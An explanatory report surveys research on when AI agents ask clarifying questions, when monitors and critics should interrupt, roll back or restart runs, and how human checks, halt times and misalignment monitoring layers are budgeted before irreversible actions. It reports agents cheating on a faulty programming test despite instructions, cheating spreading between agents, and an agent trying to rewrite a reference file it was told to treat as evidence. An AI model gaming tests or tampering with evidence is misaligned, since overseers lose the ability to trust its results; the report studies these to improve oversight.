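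In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on web tasks for simulated users, who often left out requirements. On tasks that only required finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12% and the others in fewer than 5%. On tasks that required an action, such as making a booking, GPT-6 Astra asked in 54% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 6%. The models asked many of these questions because the user had told them to ask for confirmation.

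Of 609 clarifying questions, only 24% concerned a requirement that the user had omitted, while 53% concerned something the user had already said. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, the average share of requirements it met went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be chance. Asking early helps little if the question isn't about what the user left out. The simulated users also invented details in 78% of their answers, so a real person's answers might help more.

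Agents are especially unlikely to ask about a rule they don't know exists. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four agent programs on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous information. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate the effect of answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing.

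In the runs with a missing constraint, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but obeyed the unstated rules in only 4.7%. This is close to the case that worries overseers, because the agent competently does something its user would forbid and usually doesn't ask a question that would reveal the problem. It isn't misconduct, though, since nobody had told the agent about the rule. The estimates also assume that even a late answer restores the full value of the missing information, which the MCP-Atlas results contradict.

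Overall success rates don't always show whether an agent knows when to ask for clarification. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75–89% of tasks when given complete information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. In *NFTBench* (2026), which covers tasks involving digital collectibles, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of 213 tasks. But on the 13 tasks that called for a clarification, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash on six.

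Several groups train models to ask better questions or to judge better when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a reference model assigns to the right answer. A separate reward teaches the model to ask only when a request is ambiguous. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains only a small component that chooses between asking and answering, and leaves the model that writes the questions unchanged. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 84% of cases. That test covered questions asked before answering, so it does not show whether the agent could choose a good moment to ask during a long run.

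Data from real use is older but covers far more sessions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), much as the messages in Gulati and colleagues' experiment did. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

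### What a question costs the user

By the formula for the value of information, waiting to ask is never better than asking now, because the upper limit on that value can only stay the same or fall as more actions depend on the missing fact. Waiting can still make sense because the agent may find the fact itself and a question interrupts somebody. In one MCP-Atlas task, the instructions did not specify which table held the customer records, and the agents eventually found it by looking through the database.

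Suppose that learning a fact now would raise the chance of success by 24 percentage points, and learning it five steps later would raise it by 18. The agent has an even chance of finding the fact during those five steps, and otherwise asks at the end of them. Asking now gains 24 points but always interrupts the user. Waiting gains 18 points and interrupts the user half the time. Waiting is therefore better only if avoiding an interruption is worth more than 12 points. (The numbers are invented.)

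Research on people suggests that the harm an interruption does depends on when it comes. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, summarise earlier experiments in which interruptions typically slowed people down, led to more errors and worsened their mood. Waiting for a better moment reduced these effects. This may be because people have fewer mental resources in use between finishing one task and starting the next (Bailey and Konstan, 2006).

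Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, predicted people's mental load at different points in a task and used those predictions to choose when to interrupt them. The timing affected people's mood and how favourably they viewed the interrupting system. Adamczyk and Bailey also measured task performance, but their abstract reports no difference in it. Gloria Mark and colleagues gave their 2008 study, *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, the subtitle "More Speed and Stress", which suggests that speed alone can be a misleading measure of the harm interruptions do.

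These findings concern the person who answers, not the agent. A question in the first minute, while the user is still thinking about the request, probably disrupts the user very little. The same question 40 minutes later may interrupt unrelated work. So an agent with several questions should probably ask them together, either at the start or when the user returns.

### A robot that decides whether to ask

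A robot can check for ambiguity before each stage of a task. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, describe a system that does so in four steps:

1. The robot's policy proposes several motions, and a world model predicts what each would lead to.
2. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words.
3. The same model estimates how likely each outcome is to be the one the user wants, with "none of the above" as an extra option.
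4. The system shortlists every option whose probability is above a threshold.

If the shortlist contains one motion, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its motion, and the system later trains on the correction.

Suppose the instruction is to put a block in a hole, there are two holes, and the threshold is 0.2. If the model gives the left hole 0.5, the right hole 0.4 and "none of the above" 0.1, both holes make the shortlist and the robot asks which one the user meant. If it gives the left hole 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

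Yuan and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction, the method behind some of the robot alarms. They label the correct options in a set of example tasks and, for each task, find the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option. They then set the threshold low enough that, in a chosen share of tasks, the shortlist contains all the correct options at every stage. As with the alarms, the guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples.

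Calibration matters because vision-language models are often overconfident and choose one reading of an ambiguous instruction. In ambiguous situations, the calibrated system did 30% better than earlier methods without calibration. It also asks before the robot starts the relevant motion, when no action yet depends on the answer. But the shortlist's length depends only on how many outcomes fit the instruction, so the robot may interrupt the user over a choice that makes no difference to them.

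## Deciding whether to interrupt, restart or leave a run alone

Unlike a clarification, an alarm usually conveys only a suspicion that something is wrong, and acting on it can ruin a run that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) works out when the gains from intervening outweigh the losses. This is the study mentioned at the start, in which interventions in the first two steps caused nearly all the harm.

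### When an intervention pays

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks twice, once alone and once with a monitor that intervenes. Each task falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disrupted) | D |

Three rates summarise the table:

- p = (A + C)/N, the agent's failure rate when left alone
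- r = C/(A + C), the share of failures that intervention recovers
- d = B/(B + D), the share of successes that intervention disrupts

Intervention adds C successes and removes B, so

change in success rate = (C − B)/N = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to

p > d/(r + d)

In a pilot on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time when left alone. Intervention recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so it helps only when the failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 0.82. The expected gain in the pilot is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 percentage points. It is positive because so few runs would have succeeded without intervention. With the same recovery and disruption rates, an agent that failed half the time would have lost 22 points.

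### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic to predict, after each action, whether the run would fail. On held-out tasks its AUROC was 0.94. When the critic predicted a chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The critic could intervene up to three times per run.

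They tested each response with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table gives the success rate of the best of the four versions:

| Benchmark and agent | Alone | Best intervention | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
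| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

The critic's AUROC pools runs of only 21 tasks, so it could partly reflect the difficulty of those tasks. It also does not measure how often the critic interrupts good runs. Qwen-3-8B answered 58 of 100 HotPotQA questions correctly when left alone, but the critic intervened at least three times on 78 of them. It therefore intervened at least three times on at least 36 questions that the model would have got right. The critic did best with its threshold raised to 70%, but success was still 3 points lower than with no critic. Random interventions at the critic's own rate did almost as well as the critic at its usual threshold (49% against 51%).

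Many of the disrupted runs had the right answer from the start. In one, the agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and it had the answer immediately. The critic objected, the agent began to search, the critic objected again, and the run ended without an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Runs had a limit of 15 actions, so a higher limit might have saved some of them.

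A better critic would not have helped much. If it intervened only in runs that were going to fail, d would be zero and the gain would be p × r. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues put this maximum gain at 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent. Better prediction alone cannot raise the gain above that, but a more useful correction could, because it would increase r.

Their explanation for MiniMax-M2.1's large losses, 7.3 disruptions for every recovery, is harder to accept. Their published counts for HotPotQA and GAIA show 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged. The counts for GLM-4.7 imply a substantial gain that did not appear in the experiments. The counts and the success rates probably come from different runs.

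### A pilot before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small trial before anyone switches on such a monitor:

1. Take 50 to 100 tasks from the intended use, and fix the critic, its threshold and its response.
2. Run every task with and without intervention, under otherwise identical conditions.
3. Count the recoveries and disruptions, and calculate p, r, d and the threshold d/(r + d).
4. Deploy the monitor only if p exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. If d is greater than r, prefer to run several complete attempts and choose among them.

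A pilot on 50 tasks gives only rough estimates. The ALFWorld percentages fit three attempts at each task, with 9 of 16 successes disrupted and 16 of 134 failures recovered. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be from about a third to three quarters, and the surplus of recoveries over disruptions could be chance. On the full set of 202 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the time when left alone. At that failure rate, the pilot's rates imply a gain of 8 percentage points. Intervening did help, but undoing actions gained at most 2.1 points and warnings at most 2.8.

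The trial also needs a second run of every task without intervention, because agents often get different results on the same task. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, picking the better of two runs would raise success from 57% to 68%. If neither run had a monitor, then out of every 100 questions, a plain rerun succeeds on about 11 that the first run failed, and fails on about as many that the first run got right. In the set of 100 questions above, intervention apparently disrupted 11 runs and recovered 7, but ordinary variation between runs could account for much of both numbers. This variation inflates r and d and so distorts the threshold, though it does not bias the net change.

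Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, avoided this problem by branching each run from a single saved state and making the model always choose its most probable next token. In some ALFWorld runs, they showed Qwen3-14B an out-of-date observation. They then continued each run with and without an extra "look" action, which returns a current view of the surroundings. Across 106 tasks, looking again after an observation two actions out of date rescued 17 runs and ruined 10. After a correct observation, it rescued 2 and ruined 6, so even a seemingly harmless action can derail an agent.

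They also trained a rule that predicts the chance of success with and without the extra look, and intervenes only if the look raises the predicted chance. Over 300 runs, it raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and ruining 2. A simpler rule that only detected faulty observations, and intervened about as often, rescued 6 and ruined none. The difference between the two rules could be due to chance.

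### Waiting to see whether the agent recovers

Agents correct many of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web. An alarm that went off immediately after every error would often interrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem.

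On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%, so leaving a run alone may work better with more capable agents. But some recoveries took dozens of steps. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error and 18% of those in which they fixed only some, about the same as when they fixed none.

Duan and colleagues also built a predictor that uses up to five steps ending at the error. Depending on the model, it identified 59–75% of the errors that the agent would not fix. They did not test whether intervening on these errors helped. Still, if nothing in the next few steps is irreversible, waiting two or three steps does little harm and resolves many alarms.

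### Warning the agent or undoing its work

The effect of a critique depends heavily on its content. *RIPPLE* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent continued from the same point with different critiques in its history. A critique that diagnosed the problem and gave a direction for the repair raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points over no critique. A generic critique of the same length raised it by only 2.2 points, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2. Delaying the critique lowered the rate by 16.9 points.

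*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a monitor that blocks suspect actions. The agent's success rate went from 15.9% to 13.2% with a generic message, a change within the margin of error, and rose to 22.1% with specific feedback.

A monitor that only estimates the chance of failure doesn't identify what went wrong. When Vasudev and colleagues had the agent's own model write an explanation for each alarm, Qwen-3-8B did better than with the standard warning (54.0% against 49.7%) but still worse than with no critic. MiniMax-M2.1 dropped from 36.7% to 24.7%. An explanation written to justify a false alarm may well mislead the agent.

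Undoing actions also repairs files and other parts of the environment, which a warning doesn't do. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests an earlier method of this kind, GA-Rollback, on ALFWorld. The method raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 67.2% to 77.6% but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 85.8% to 62.7%. This fits the condition for intervention, since the stronger agent already succeeded more often, leaving fewer failed runs to rescue and more successful ones to disrupt.

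Their own method first checks whether the run needs help. If so, the method returns the run to the latest point that avoids the problem and gives the agent notes on what went wrong. In a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks without help, 69.4% with undoing alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, compared undoing with restarting on 82 long engineering tasks. After each submission, an automatic checker told the agent the first requirement it had not met. The agent then responded in one of three ways:

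| Response to a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to an earlier point, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Without the notes, GPT-5.4 succeeded 51.2% of the time after returning to an earlier point, less often than if it had continued. Restarting can also do worse than continuing. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, restarting lowered success from 78.7% to 70.8%, while returning to an earlier point raised it to 83.1%.

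Going back to an earlier state can also move the point of no return. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had failed the same requirement five times in a row, and found that continuing rescued 4 while going back rescued 15. But their checker rejected only unfinished work, so acting on its rejections risked few successes. An early alarm is much less certain. Their system also restores only files in the agent's workspace and can't take back a network request.

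### Restarting after an early alarm

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines an early alarm, FailFast, with a restart for software repairs. FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that takes as input the bug description and the agent's last eight steps. The researchers trained it on the outcomes of finished runs and on progress during each run, which they measured by testing the unfinished repair at each stage. They also trained it to rank successful attempts above failed attempts at the same repair, which should make it less dependent on task difficulty, though they report no within-task AUROC.

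FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20 steps of a run, when its scores are noisy, and after that only once enough high scores have accumulated. Runs last at most 100 steps. With a threshold meant to stop 5% of successful runs, it saved 14.6–20.4% of the tokens used by four agents. An alarm based only on step count saved 10–12%.

Those savings come from stopping runs without replacing them. For Qwen3.6-27B, the alarm stopped 13.4% of runs, about a quarter of which would have succeeded, so the agent's success rate would fall from 66.6% to about 63.4%. Tokens per solved task would still fall by roughly 16%.

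The other half of the system, RestartSmart, gives the same model a second attempt. It lets the old run continue until its next edits seem complete, saves those edits and starts a new run without the old conversation. The new agent sees the original code but can inspect, apply or remove the saved edits. Its instructions say that these edits may be wrong and that it should reproduce the bug first.

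For this experiment, Wang and colleagues used a looser threshold, meant to stop 25% of successful runs. It stopped 194 of Qwen3.6-27B's 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Response to the alarm | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the run alone | 0 | 0 | 66.6% |
| Restart from scratch | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 66.8% |
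| Restart with the old edits available | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 71.8% |

The condition for intervention explains the difference. Since r and d here cover only the stopped runs, p is the share of those runs that would have failed, 114/194 or 0.59. Restarting from scratch has a threshold of 0.58, so it gains almost nothing. Keeping the edits lowers the threshold to 0.23, mainly because the agent rarely loses a good repair. A more accurate alarm would help by raising p, and a better restart by lowering d.

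The restarts that kept the old edits used 44% more tokens than single uninterrupted runs, and the restarts from scratch used 18% more. For two other agents, keeping the edits raised success by 3 to 4 points, while restarting from scratch raised it by 1.4 to 2.6 points. The difference between the methods could be due to chance for either agent alone.

Wang and colleagues also tried warnings written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. With these warnings, the success rate of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose by 4.2 points and that of Qwen3.6-27B fell by 3.2, but neither change was statistically significant.

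### Finishing first and choosing afterwards

An operator can also avoid disrupting runs by letting each one finish, making a second attempt and keeping the better result. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that always choosing the better of two runs would add 7 to 11 points, compared with 4 to 8 for intervention with perfect prediction. However, this takes about twice as much compute as a single run, and the operator needs a way to recognise the better answer. When the researchers used the critic to choose between a successful and a failed attempt, it picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B.

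Retrying based on an agent's final confidence and allocating budgets by task also let runs finish. All these options are suitable only when a bad run does no damage along the way.

### When a failure costs more than a lost success

The condition treats a recovered failure and a lost success as equally important. The following extension is not in *The Intervention Paradox*, and nobody has tested it experimentally. Suppose a failure costs k times as much as a lost success. Intervention then pays when

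k × p × r > (1 − p) × d, so p > d/(k × r + d)

With k = 10, the ALFWorld threshold falls from 0.82 to about 0.32 (0.56/1.76). An operator would then accept many more disruptions to prevent one failure.

This holds only if disrupted runs do little harm, for instance by ending with an unfinished report. If an interruption can make a good run delete the wrong database, disrupted runs do as much harm as the failures that interrupting was meant to prevent, and the threshold goes back to about 0.82. A pilot for a high-stakes use therefore has to record what kind of failure each run ended in.

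The weights can also favour leaving the agent alone. Xiao and colleagues weight potential harm from intervening twice as heavily as potential rescue. The same weighting would raise the ALFWorld threshold to 0.90, just above the agent's failure rate of 0.89.

### Stopping a harmful act

An overseer who wants to steer an agent back to success needs a useful correction, an agent that can act on it, and enough remaining steps. Preventing a harmful act only requires stopping the run before the act takes place, so an agent may still be easy to stop long after it is too late to rescue its task.

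Let p now be the chance that a run will do serious harm if nobody stops it, and suppose that harm is as bad as losing k successes. Stopping the run in time prevents all the harm but forfeits any success, so r and d are both 1 and the threshold becomes 1/(k + 1). With k = 10, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds about 9%. How badly the agent handles corrections, the main problem in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, does not affect this threshold.

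However, p is no longer the failure rate, because an agent can complete its task and do harm in the process. Serious harm is probably much rarer than failure, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and an alarm catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Only about 1.6% of flagged runs would be harmful, so stopping all of them would pay only if the harm cost more than about 62 lost successes. (The numbers are invented.)

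Blocking individual actions can also lower an agent's success rate. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a safety monitor that reviewed every action and blocked those it judged unsafe. It cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 34.1%, but made little difference to GPT-5.4 mini's. In one case, it stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file that it had been instructed to treat as evidence. That block may have been right even if it made the agent fail the task, so the success rate alone can't show whether such a monitor is worth using.

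### When other agents have seen the act

Stopping or rejecting one agent's misconduct may not contain it if other agents can see what it did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

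Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

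These experiments measure how cheating spreads between agents, not when a single agent commits to it during a run, but one result is relevant to restarts. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting with a fresh agent may therefore remove much of a bad influence that would persist if the same conversation continued.

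## Placing checks before the first action that cannot be undone

When an alarm is too slow to stop a harmful action, an operator can speed up the alarm or require a check before the action. With such a check, the agent can still read, search and draft freely, but it needs approval for any binding action, meaning one that nobody can fully undo, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. The check only has to judge one proposed action, not forecast how the run will end, and it can use everything the agent has seen and done so far.

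### Holding an edit until the agent has looked around

ECLoop, the system in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, applies this idea to coding agents, although the edits it delays are easy to undo. It sits between the agent and the code and works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the bug report and the structure of the code, then writes conditions such as "before editing a function, look at the functions that call it".
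2. ECLoop matches each condition to actual functions and files, and drops any condition it cannot check. It can match some of them only when the agent proposes an edit, because until then nobody knows whose callers matter.
3. It records what the agent opens, searches and runs. A condition counts as met only if this record contains the required event, whatever the agent claims to have done.
4. The agent receives an updated list of the unmet conditions at every step.
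5. When the agent tries to edit code or submit its repair, ECLoop checks the conditions that apply to that action. If any are unmet, it holds the action and tells the agent what is missing. It never holds up reading or searching.

In the invented parser bug from earlier, the agent blames the cache. It proposes to edit a cache function that two other functions call, but it has opened only one of those callers. ECLoop holds the edit and names the unopened caller. If that caller shows that the data is already wrong before it reaches the cache, the agent has a reason to drop its diagnosis before it changes any code.

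The researchers tested ECLoop on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two models in two agent programs, the minimal mini-swe-agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI:

| Program and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Newly solved | Newly failed | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
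| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

In the first row, ECLoop recovered 68 of 219 failures (31%) and disrupted 9 of 281 successes (3%). By the condition for intervention, ECLoop at those rates produces a net gain in successes for any agent that fails more than about 9% of the time. The interventions in Vasudev and colleagues' ALFWorld pilot needed a failure rate above 82%. One likely reason for the difference is that ECLoop points to something specific the agent can read, which a failure score does not. Still, nine losses is surprisingly few, and the experiment had no plain rerun to measure how many losses ordinary variation between runs would produce.

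With the delays, average token use per task fell by 1.5–10.2%, even counting the call that writes the conditions. This is probably because the agents used fewer tokens on repairs that were not working.

Holding back an early action seems to matter more than giving the agent advice. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system, 63 without the running list of missing evidence, and 58 when nothing stopped it from acting early. It also solved 58 when a prose summary replaced the structured conditions. In a separate comparison on all 500 tasks, having each model review and revise its own finished repair lowered success by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers conclude that review after the fact cannot make up for a decision based on too little evidence. But the reviewing model had no list of evidence to look for, so the comparison does not isolate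 the effect of timing.

ECLoop holds the same edit at most three times, then allows it and records which conditions were unmet. This rule caused the few new task failures, in which the agent kept proposing a wrong edit until ECLoop allowed it. The rule is reasonable when the agent can change the file back, but a binding action should go to a person for a decision after the third hold.

The same model writes the conditions and does the repair, so it may overlook the same thing twice. A vague bug report produces vague conditions. ECLoop can verify that the agent opened a function, but not that the agent understood it. This last limit matters because a coding agent often goes wrong before its first edit. In Shen and colleagues' matplotlib example, a check on the first edit would have come 17 steps after the agent went wrong and could have helped only by making it reconsider.

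### Asking a person along the way

A person can do the checking instead. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip. Seven disliked being consulted only at the end. When the result looked wrong, participants usually scanned the run from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that step.

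The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time still needed is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. "Diagnose" covers inspecting steps i + 1 to m, and "redo" covers repeating steps m to j. R(x) is the shortest expected time from verified step x to the end. The method works backwards from the last step to find the schedule that takes the least time.

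Suppose it takes 10 seconds to confirm a result, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one, as in one of the paper's simulations. An agent makes its only mistake at step 2 of 12. If the user checks only at the end, the mistake costs 10 seconds to notice, 6 to locate and 110 to redo, plus 10 to confirm the new result, or 136 seconds in all. With checks after steps 4, 8 and 12, the total is 76 seconds, because the agent redoes only three steps. If there is no mistake, however, the three checks take 30 seconds and the single check takes 10. (Both totals leave out the time to explain the correction, which is the same either way.)

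In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's schedule, tasks took 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Most of the benefit came from early errors:

| Position of the error | Change in total time |
|---|---|
| Early | about −29% |
| Middle | about −2% |
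| Late | +4.5% |

The overall saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Each person did six trials with an error and one without, and the comparison appears to cover only the six with an error. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and in those runs the extra checks only add time.

The burden on reviewers is also easy to underestimate. Across both schedules, people spent an average of 32 seconds confirming results, 22 seconds diagnosing errors and 196 seconds waiting for the agent. Intermediate checks cut diagnosis time by 17%, or about four seconds, but increased the time spent confirming. So most of the time saved was waiting time, which matters less to someone who would have been doing other work. Most participants (39 of 48) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. But participants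 had nothing else to do during the 15-minute session, whereas a real user may have to break off another task, with the drawbacks that research on interruptions describes.

The model also schedules few intermediate checks once agents become reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed confirmations after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only at the end when the agent got 99% right. Checking only at the end makes sense if time is all that's at stake and the agent can redo every step, but not if step 9 wires money to a stranger. As future work, Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

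They also recommend that users review a plan before the agent starts, because early errors often come from a poorly communicated goal. A review at that point would fit the short window in which Gulati and colleagues found goal information useful on MCP-Atlas. But a plan can be too vague to reveal the error. In the hypothetical sales report, a plan that began "query third-quarter sales" would have looked correct to everybody, while one that gave the months would have exposed the mistake before action 3.

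### What people manage in practice

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork, carried out for the research institute Data & Society, in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. It distinguishes between steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it live and auditing its work afterwards, and reports difficulties with all three.

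Auditing an agent's procedure caught an error that a check of its result had missed. The agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It measured one fly instead of the whole group, but its answer fell within the accepted range because that fly was, by chance, close to the average. Such audits can be slow. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading that log at 240 words a minute takes about half an hour.

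The laboratory's lead researcher monitored the agents' work by looking for a few signs of error. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so anyone who sees a plot in which they don't can quickly tell that something is wrong. Other errors are not visible in the plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so the example shows what a useful live display might contain but provides little evidence about how well people cope with one.

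A scientist steering an agent has to decide how much to spell out in the prompt. In one small experiment, the agent did somewhat worse with a sparse prompt but used more tokens with a detailed one. A detailed prompt also requires the scientist to foresee likely mistakes and write out much of the method, which is part of the work the agent was meant to take over.

Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button is useless to somebody who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They want companies that build agents to show a few important cues, and organisations that use them to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop a run. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, and from people whose job was to find the agents' mistakes and who probably looked more closely than ordinary users do.

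### The time budget

If an action does not wait for approval, a monitor can prevent it only when

observing + scoring + deciding + halting < time left before the binding action

Observing means getting the relevant data to the monitor, which for a robot includes waiting for its next camera image. Scoring is the monitor's computation. Deciding covers everything between a high score and the order to stop, and halting is the delay before the order takes effect.

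Stopping an agent usually takes time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is one of the safeguards that OpenAI outlined in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. An agent that acts every five seconds can take up to seven more actions in that time, so to be sure of preventing a binding action, somebody has to give the order to stop at least eight actions ahead. A command that the agent has already issued may also keep running after its output stops.

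Deciding can take far longer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring: probes on the model's activations, a model that reviews flagged activity, two further stages of automated investigation, and finally people. The company had set time targets for an earlier version in August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system's first sign of concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. Combined with the later halt time, these limits give the following budget:

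| Stage | Longest time | Actions, at one every five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alert | 30 minutes | 360 |
| Ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 360 |
| Halting | 35 seconds | 7 |
| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 727 |

These are upper limits, and the current system may be much faster, but the proportions show that the decision takes much longer than the halt. Making the halt ten seconds faster saves two actions, while making the decision ten minutes faster saves 120. The 30-minute rule is worth copying in one respect, which is that the activity stops if nobody can settle the question in time. Control Room similarly stops the models' output if the system itself goes down.

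An alert does not always stop the agent. According to OpenAI's documentation for outside developers, for the models its misalignment monitoring covers, the system can block further steps only if a request uses one of three mechanisms that let it recognise a continuing conversation. For other requests to the same interface, it can alert the developer but does not stop the agent. The system does not monitor requests through the older Chat Completions interface.

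### Moving the binding action later

A monitor that decides faster tends to decide less carefully. Instead of speeding up the monitor, an operator can give it more time before anything becomes permanent.

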